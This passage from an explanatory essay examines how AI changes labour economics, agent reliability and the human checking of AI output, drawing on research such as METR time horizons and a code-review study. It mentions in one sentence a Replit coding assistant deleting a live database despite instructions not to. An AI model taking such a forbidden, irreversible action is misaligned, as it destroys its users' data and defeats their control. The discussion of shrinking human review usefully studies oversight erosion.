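A low price has a more limited effect while AI still relies on people. It gives the insurer a reason to hand its claims to AI, and it weakens the bargaining position of a clerk who asks for a raise. But every draft still needs a reviewer, and three in ten still need a clerk. If those people walked out together, the insurer could not complete its claims properly, just as before it used AI. In this example, AI lets the insurer employ fewer people long before it can do without them, and each person who remains might even be harder to replace.

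A low price also doesn't determine who gets the income from the computers or who decides what they work on. A country could in principle have very cheap AI, spread its profits widely and leave the important decisions to voters.

Cheap computing also can't make up for work that AI can't do. If none of the AI's drafts passed, the insurer would pay $2 to run the AI, $8 to check its draft and $50 for the clerk, a total of $60 for a job that used to cost $50. Even if running the AI were free, each claim would still cost $8 more than it did with the clerk alone.

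## Breadth: how much of the work AI must cover

Suppose a lawyer works 40 hours a week and AI becomes able to do 36 of them for nothing. She still has to do the other four herself, say because only a person may appear in court. If she spends her whole week in court, she can handle ten times as many cases as before, but no more than that, however good the AI gets at its part. In general:

greatest possible gain in output per worker = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI can't do

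The breadth of AI is the share of tasks it can do acceptably. AI that covers half of a job can at most double a worker's output. At 90% the limit is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. A bottleneck task, such as a lawyer's court appearance, is one that AI can't do and without which the rest of the work has little value.

How many lawyers keep their jobs then depends on how many cases clients bring. If cheaper cases lead people to bring ten times as many, every lawyer keeps her job, but if people bring the same number as before, nine in ten lawyers lose theirs, even though nobody can finish a case without a lawyer.

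### When the quality of tasks multiplies

The lawyer could also use her free hours to prepare each case better instead of taking on more. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study what automation does when workers can make this choice. They use the economist Michael Kremer's idea that the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so one botched task can ruin the whole product. Kremer named the idea after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The labour economist David Autor used it in 2015 to draw the hopeful conclusion that if machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

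In an invented example, an estimator at a building firm has ten hours to prepare a bid, which involves ten tasks such as reading the drawings, pricing the materials and checking the insurance. A serious mistake in any task makes the bid worthless, while a bid without one is worth $1,000 to the firm. If she spends one hour on a task, she has an 80% chance of getting it right, and each doubling of the time halves the risk of a mistake. An AI system gets each task right 95% of the time.

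- Without AI, the chance that she gets all ten tasks right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the average bid is worth $107.
- If AI does six tasks, she has two and a half hours for each of the other four and gets each right 92% of the time. The chance of a good bid is 0.95⁶ × 0.92⁴, or about 53%.

| Tasks done by AI | Her hours per remaining task | Her chance of getting each right | Value of the average bid |
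|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | $107 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 82% | $159 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 86% | $298 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 92% | $527 |
| 9 | 10 | 98% | $618 |
| 10 | none | none | $599 |

The AI can be useful without being better than the estimator. If it got the first task right only 70% of the time, the average bid would still rise to $117, because she would have more time for the other nine. A manager who compared the AI with the estimator on that task alone would wrongly reject the AI.

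Now suppose the AI costs $60 per task. Handing over one task adds $52 to the value of the bid, so it isn't worth doing. Handing over six adds $420 and costs $360. The firm might therefore use no AI for years and then give it six tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms can automate tasks in bundles like this even when the technology improves smoothly.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. With six tasks automated, $167 is left after paying for the AI, compared with $107 before, and some of the extra $60 could go to the estimator. Researchers often estimate how much AI threatens a job by averaging over its tasks. Gans and Goldfarb argue that this overstates how many people would be displaced because it ignores which tasks are bottlenecks.

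The last row of the table is less comforting. If AI can't do the tenth task at all, the firm can't send out a bid without the estimator, and she could in principle demand most of the $618. But if AI can do that task as well as it does the others, the firm can produce bids worth $599 without her. She would add only $19, so the firm would pay her at most that for the day. Her bargaining power depends on how hard she is to replace, and she can lose nearly all of it while she is still better than AI at her one remaining task.

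The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Even if fast-improving machines do most of the work, the tasks people still do limit total output, so growth speeds up only slowly.

### Why wages could fall before the last task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also assume that tasks depend on one another, but reach a much gloomier result. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As AI advances, a threshold moves up this ranking. Either machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it.

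In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much machine capacity as human labour. When machines can do half of the tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of machine work, and each remaining task gets only 2 units of human work. Human labour is scarce, so wages are high. As automation spreads, the same machines are spread over more tasks and the same people over fewer. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%, every task gets 11 units. An extra person then adds no more output than an extra machine would, and earns no more.

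The paper's formulas give these values for that example, with wages and output both starting at 1:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In the table, wages rise until about 80% of tasks are automated. They then fall by about 85%, back to their level before any automation, even though people are still indispensable for almost a tenth of all tasks and the economy produces eleven times as much. The share of automated tasks at which wages return to that level depends on how much machine capacity there is. If machine capacity only equalled human labour, it would be 50%.

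Building more machines can therefore keep wages up. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which makes people less scarce, and investment, which makes them scarcer. In their simulation of an economy that automates everything within 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of the work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines. But if the supply of something essential, such as land or minerals, is fixed, investment eventually falls behind and wages fall, even if some tasks always remain for people.

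The two papers differ on whether workers remain scarce in the work that is left. Gans and Goldfarb follow a worker who concentrates her fixed amount of time on her remaining tasks. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, anyone can do any human task, so everyone AI displaces competes for the same shrinking set of tasks. The estimator's last task could make her rich if few people can do it, but not if thousands of former estimators and accountants can learn it in a month.

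Real work falls somewhere between these assumptions, since a displaced accountant can't become a surgeon in a month. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills, and find that a shrinking group of star workers could earn more and more while AI devalues most other people's work. That seems more realistic than either simple assumption.

A valuable bottleneck also attracts automation, as farming does in Restrepo's model. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks depend strongly on one another, investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with little data, so automation keeps spreading and the owners of capital receive a growing share of income. A high wage for the last human task may therefore not last long.

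### What AI can do now

Two tests of how much paid work AI could do, both from October 2025, gave very different results. OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. A task took an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since.

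The other test came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They included architectural plans, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. The AI received the client's brief and files and had to deliver the complete project. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth about 1.2% of the total price. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

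Scores on this second test have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% and the next-best model 21.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Better models explain only part of the rise. The first systems could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI criticising its drafts.

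A model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index because GDPval breaks the work into pieces first. Each GDPval task states exactly what the expert wants and includes the necessary background. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also come with a full brief, but they often require many files that must fit together, and one bad file can make the whole delivery unacceptable. If each project had ten parts and AI had an independent 70% chance of getting each part right, it would complete only 3% of projects. At 91.5% per part, it would complete 41%. A moderate improvement on each part can make AI much more likely to complete the whole project, as it did with the estimator's bids.

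But multiplication can't be the whole explanation, because AI would then fail more often on longer projects, which presumably have more parts, and the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern. The kind of work seems to matter more. The models tested in July failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Much of the freelance work also requires a system to find errors in its own output by looking or listening. GDPval contains more of the documents and spreadsheets that language models already handled well.

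Neither test covers a whole job, because both leave out physical work and conversations with clients. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that need a team. So a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her own organisation, Epoch AI, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of an employee. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

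### Occupations, firms and whole populations

AI can weaken an occupation long before it can do the whole job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' hourly rates became more useful for predicting whom clients hired, while their ratings, education and job history became less so. These changes came while the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%, although the exposed work was presumably the kind AI does best.

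Some freelancers may have gained. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. That fits the idea that AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, but clients may just use AI for bigger projects, and OpenAI has a stake in the finding.

The share of an occupation's work that AI must take over to weaken the occupation depends mainly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If AI takes over 30% of the work, customers must buy 43% more to keep everyone employed for the same hours. If it takes over 50%, they must buy twice as much. Where lower prices bring in few extra orders, as with insurance claims, automating a third or a half of the work may leave many workers competing for too few jobs.

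For a firm's staff, the average share of work that AI covers matters less than the tasks that are hardest for it to cover. The appliance maker might give AI 95% of its office work and still depend on two engineers who certify that its kettles are safe. Like the insurer's reviewer, those two would keep their bargaining power, while their colleagues would have very little. To weaken the whole staff, AI would have to cover nearly every task for which the firm can't quickly hire somebody else, or the firm would have to reorganise its work so that it no longer needs those tasks.

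A whole population is harder to weaken, because AI would have to make human labour plentiful in most kinds of work at once, including jobs that don't exist yet. But new jobs may offer little protection. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job usually combines existing mental tasks in a new way, so an AI that can do those tasks may be able to do the new job as soon as somebody invents it. Their figures of 50% and 91% illustrate how the threshold moves and aren't forecasts. Nobody has counted the tiny tasks in their model, and scores on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index can't replace that count.

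AI wouldn't have to cover all work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that total income from work can collapse even while the remaining jobs pay as well as ever. If 2% of today's workers kept jobs at five times the present average wage, total wages would fall to a tenth of today's level. Those workers could still threaten to strike, but the other 98% would have no work to withhold.

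A country could keep some bottlenecks on purpose. Korinek and Suh consider jobs that a society reserves for people although machines could do them, such as those of judges and priests, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing. It would take a great many, since a few thousand reserved jobs would have too little effect on everyone else's wages.

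## Reliability: how dependable AI agents are

The building firm's bid had only ten tasks, and AI that got each one right 95% of the time produced a good bid about 60% of the time. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or sending emails, may need hundreds of steps to finish a job, which gives it more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish nine in ten of these jobs, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

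### Ord's half-life model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this length is the time a skilled person would take. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

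Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls in the same way as a radioactive material decays:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour task as reliably by treating it as two eight-hour tasks in a row.

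The formula also gives the longest task an agent can do at a higher success rate. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is about what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it predicts:

- 3.9 hours at 80% success
- 10 minutes at 99%
- 1 minute at 99.9%

Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. In 2025, when horizons were doubling about every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. If that pace continued and the half-life model were right, this delay would be about a year and a half.

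### How the model fits METR's data

In Ord's half-life model, an AI's 80% horizon is about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with the 93 minutes the half-life model predicts. METR later estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, compared with a prediction of at least 5 hours.

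The model fits people even less well. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6% instead of 0.4%, which seems to be a mistake.)

Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

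success rate = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant failure rate. The table compares the two versions for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, using Ord's typical value for AI of 0.6.

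| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| Longest task at 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds |
| Longest task at 99.9% | 1 min | under 1 second |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A failure rate that falls as a task goes on would help a laboratory that wants an occasional success on a very long problem, but it would hurt an insurer that wants short tasks done correctly nearly every time.

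The 37-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because Hamilton found that METR's own curve fits the data about equally well, and Ord points out that this curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The 99% level matters most for unsupervised work, but it is also the level we know least about, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

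The failure rate may also only appear to fall, while staying constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent, giving it a half-life of 50 hours on those tasks and 2 hours on the rest. It completes 43% of 12-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then predict 19% for 24-hour tasks, but the agent completes 36%, because nearly all of its successes come from tasks that suit it.

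*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't be used to tell these explanations apart, but that repeated attempts at the same task can help. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. Using METR's records of individual attempts, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models in the older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. This result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human times. The paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics.

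A more direct test is to make the same kind of task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the pattern that fit best was success falling by a constant proportion with each increase in length, as it does when errors compound. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then got much worse. How fast success fell depended almost as much on the type of task as on the model. Errors therefore seem to compound, but a single half-life for each model is too simple a description.

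### What the gap between 50% and 80% means

Part of the gap may come from METR's method. In a note from March, METR (2026) explains that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and that its curve can only fit these failures by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves also raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

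But occasional failures on five-minute tasks are a real problem for an employer, even if they distort the curve. Even after these corrections, an employer who needs success four times out of five must give the agent tasks much shorter than the headline figure. That may not be much of an obstacle to gradual loss of control, because three hours is long enough for many of the separate tasks that make up office work, if the figure holds outside software.

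An agent's time horizon on METR's tasks often won't carry over to other work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the agent has to use a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most work, and they are scored automatically. The human times come mostly from people new to the project, so a task that takes them three hours might take an experienced employee much less.

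METR calls its 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Of the 228 tasks in its newer set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured people's times for five of those. It estimated the rest, and those estimates can easily be off by a factor of three or four. No task is longer than 30 hours. The strongest models now complete most of the set, so their horizons depend on a handful of long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

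As of early September 2026, Mythos Preview was the newest model with an estimate on METR's page, and that estimate is for an older version than the one Anthropic launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* mentions a predicted time horizon of about 40 hours for the launch version, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

### Four kinds of reliability

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took ideas from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided reliability into four dimensions:

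- *Consistency*: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: whether it copes when a tool fails, data arrive in a new format or a user words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: whether its confidence is a good guide to its success.
- *Safety*: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it does.

They define twelve measures in total. The most important one for an employer is probably outcome consistency:

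outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Each task's score depends on the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five attempts, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three of five.

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time on ten tasks. One always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other completes each task in three out of five attempts and scores 0.04. An employer can give the first agent its six tasks and leave the other four to a person, but someone has to check all of the second agent's work.

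Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One test was GAIA, with 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent serves simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

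Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings of each instruction, injected tool and login errors with 20% probability, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents recovered well from tool failures, but some still failed after harmless rewordings.

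Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not much better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which a reviewer would need to know. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The finding of small overall gains depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, which improved noticeably. Scores for coping with tool failures and new data formats were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time, which may matter to an auditor but doesn't matter to a customer who gets the right refund.

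The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its two tests cover little of the work agents do, and the team used only one agent setup for each. Safety was judged by a language model, which can make mistakes. The team also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where possible, which may make the models look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. With only five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still average 0.2 for outcome consistency.

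Reliability needs separate attention from capability as long as models make mistakes. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with 100% accuracy would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer. But they call this point "practically vacuous", because current models are far from that level on realistic tests, and researchers keep making the tests harder.

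The objection is a little stronger than that reply suggests. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores 0.96 for outcome consistency, so greater capability removes most of the inconsistency even before the agent is perfect. Researchers move on to harder tests, but an employer can keep using AI for the same invoices until it has practically mastered them. The average success rate still doesn't measure how bad the remaining failures are. Hardly anyone will mind a typing error in 1% of invoices, but they will mind if the agent deletes the accounts.

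### When errors can be repaired

The 37% figure for 100 steps holds only if every mistake ruins the job. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% per step to 0.1%, and its chance of completing the job rises to about 90%. Correcting a mistake requires noticing it in time and being able to undo it. Programming often meets both conditions, because tests show when the code fails and the earlier version is still available. A payment to the wrong person, however, may be impossible to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

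Agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. METR's original paper compared failed attempts by an older and a newer model and found that the newer one adapted to its mistakes much more often, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback on their progress.

Retrying the whole task can also help, but only if the failure was partly bad luck. METR found that on tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, five attempts would raise the share of tasks it completed at least once from 50% to about 66%. More attempts couldn't raise that share past about two-thirds, because GPT-5 always fails the remaining tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task instead, five attempts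 would raise the share to 97%.

Someone or something also has to pick out the successful attempt. A computer program can do this if the task has a clear test, and another agent might do it for some other tasks. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide, since on τ-bench most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures. Five attempts also cost five times as much as one, which hardly matters if an insurance claim costs $2 to process but matters a great deal if it costs $60.

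For now, people do much of the work of fixing agents' mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. These successes can therefore include a person's help, unlike successes in METR's tests. The figure comes from a company with skilled staff and an interest in showing progress. An intervention could also range from answering a quick question to rescuing the project.

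Even so, an employer could save a lot of labour at this level of reliability. If half of all six-hour tasks needed 30 minutes of a person's help, the average would be 15 minutes per task, and one person could look after as many as 24 tasks in the six hours it takes to do one. But she would need to know which tasks required her help, because checking every result thoroughly might take longer than the help itself.

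## When organizations stop checking AI's work

An employer can also let some of an AI's work go out unchecked. The AI doesn't have to be perfect for this to make sense. Its mistakes only have to be so rare or so cheap that looking for them costs more than they do. A check is worth paying for as long as:

cost of a check < error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

The loss per error is what the firm saves by catching a mistake, after paying to fix it.

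A hypothetical insurer pays a reviewer $10 to check each claim its AI drafts. She catches 80% of the bad ones, and each one she misses costs $500.

- If 5% of drafts are bad, the average check saves 5% × 80% × $500 = $20, so the insurer keeps her.
- If 1% are bad, the average check saves $4, so it doesn't.
- The insurer breaks even at $10 ÷ (80% × $500), or 2.5%.

An AI that gets one claim in fifty wrong isn't especially dependable, but the insurer would save $2 per claim by letting its mistakes through.

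The $500 is an average across large and small claims. If 1% of drafts are bad, checking saves money on any claim where a mistake would cost more than $1,250. So a sensible insurer would probably stop sending the reviewer small, routine claims first and keep sending large ones for years.

### What moves the threshold

The 2.5% depends entirely on the other numbers. The table changes one thing at a time.

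| Change to the example | Error rate below which the insurer stops checking |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| A mistake costs $5,000 | 0.25% |
| Waiting for the check loses another $10 of business | 5% |
| Reviewers are scarce, and overtime doubles the cost of a check | 5% |
| A second AI catches half of the errors first | 5% |
| Customers bear 60% of the loss | 6.25% |

Speed and volume both raise the threshold. When an AI drafts a claim in a minute, an hour's wait for the reviewer is more noticeable, and an AI that drafts ten times as many claims can produce more than the trained reviewers can check. But the formula leaves out a danger of volume, which is that an AI can repeat the same mistake in thousands of claims before anybody notices. The insurer can guard against this fairly cheaply by checking a sample. If 5% of 10,000 claims contain the same mistake, a reviewer who checks one claim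 in a hundred will see it about five times.

In the last row, which is the most worrying, most mistakes leave customers underpaid and few customers complain. With an error rate of 5%, a $10 check prevents $20 of losses, but the insurer would have borne only $8 of that. It therefore drops the check, even though the check prevents losses worth twice its cost. At error rates between 2.5% and 6.25%, the insurer stops checking although society would benefit if it continued. A law that made the insurer pay for the whole loss would give it a reason to keep checking until the error rate fell to 2.5%, if customers or inspectors could find the mistakes.

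### Checking only the last step

So far the reviewer has checked one piece of work at a time. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, economists study work that consists of several steps in a fixed order. If a person does every other step, she has to look at what the AI hands her each time. If the AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, she looks only at the result of the last one. Adding a step to a chain therefore adds no checking, although it does make the chain more likely to fail. The expected time she spends on a chain is:

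time to prompt the AI and check the last step ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × …)

She divides by the success rates because she repeats the whole chain until it works.

For example, suppose an analyst collects data, cleans it and writes a report. The steps take her 30, 10 and 60 minutes by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its output takes 12 minutes per step. The AI succeeds 90% of the time at collecting, 80% at cleaning and 90% at writing.

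- If the AI collects and writes while she cleans the data herself, she spends 12 ÷ 0.9 = 13.3 minutes on the first step, 10 on the second and 13.3 on the third, or about 37 minutes in total.
- If the AI does all three steps and she checks only the report, she spends 12 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 19 minutes.

The analyst is better than the AI at cleaning data. Cleaning takes her 10 minutes, while supervising the AI takes 12, even if it never fails. She still gives the step to the AI, because if she kept it, she would have to stop and check the work twice. With these numbers, the AI would have to fail about 60% of the time before she would do the cleaning herself.

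Chains are therefore another reason, besides Gans and Goldfarb's, why a firm may suddenly automate several steps at once. Demirer and colleagues give an example with a short first step that takes a lot of skill and a long, easy second one. As the AI improves, the firm first uses it only for the easy step and saves a little. Later it switches to a chain, with a single, less skilled worker supervising both steps. By the paper's formula, the AI completes the difficult step only about a fifth of the time when the firm switches. The firm does so because retrying is cheap and it no longer has to pay for a highly skilled worker.

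This result relies on the generous assumption that the worker at the end of the chain recognises every failure. A report based on badly cleaned data may look just like one based on good data, particularly to somebody who has never cleaned data. A longer chain probably lowers the share of errors caught, but the model holds that share at 100%.

Some evidence suggests that chains matter in practice. Demirer and colleagues combined descriptions of American occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI already did the neighbouring ones. However, the order of the steps in each occupation came from a language model, so some sequences may not match how people work.

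### Code review at one software company

The best field evidence on how AI use affects checking comes from programming. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is added. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer.

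The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold. But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
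| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the changes, and reviewed them less thoroughly. About a third of the changes went in without any person reviewing them, up from a ninth before. Of the changes that a person did review, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still wrote around three commented reviews per month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

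Reviewers may approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found no problems, so these figures don't prove that they had stopped examining the code. Some evidence even suggests that they review AI-written code more closely. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of the same size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Reviewers may be examining a smaller share of AI-written code, but examining that share more carefully.

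The code did not get obviously worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. A manager with a monthly target is also least likely to count those problems. The study covered one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and unusually keen management.

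Other programmers also seem to be checking AI's work less. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that a person wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that between 13% and 23% of the developers it surveyed had let AI produce review comments on its own. Its interviews suggest that teams turned to AI review because they had too much to read. The survey data show only correlations.

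When a second AI checks the first one's work, a human check looks less worthwhile, as in the fifth row of the insurer's table. The calculation assumes that the person still catches 80% of the mistakes the second AI misses. If she overlooks the same kinds of mistake as both AIs, her check is worth even less, but more mistakes get out. AI checkers can also work less well than expected. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after its AI quality-control tools fell short, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

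### When the checker stops looking

A firm can require human approval and still lose most of its benefit if the approver accepts whatever the AI suggests. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence "automation bias," and have studied it since long before chatbots existed.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to most of the events they were supposed to notice. These volunteers noticed 59% of the events the aid missed, although their instruments clearly showed those events. Volunteers without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

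Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

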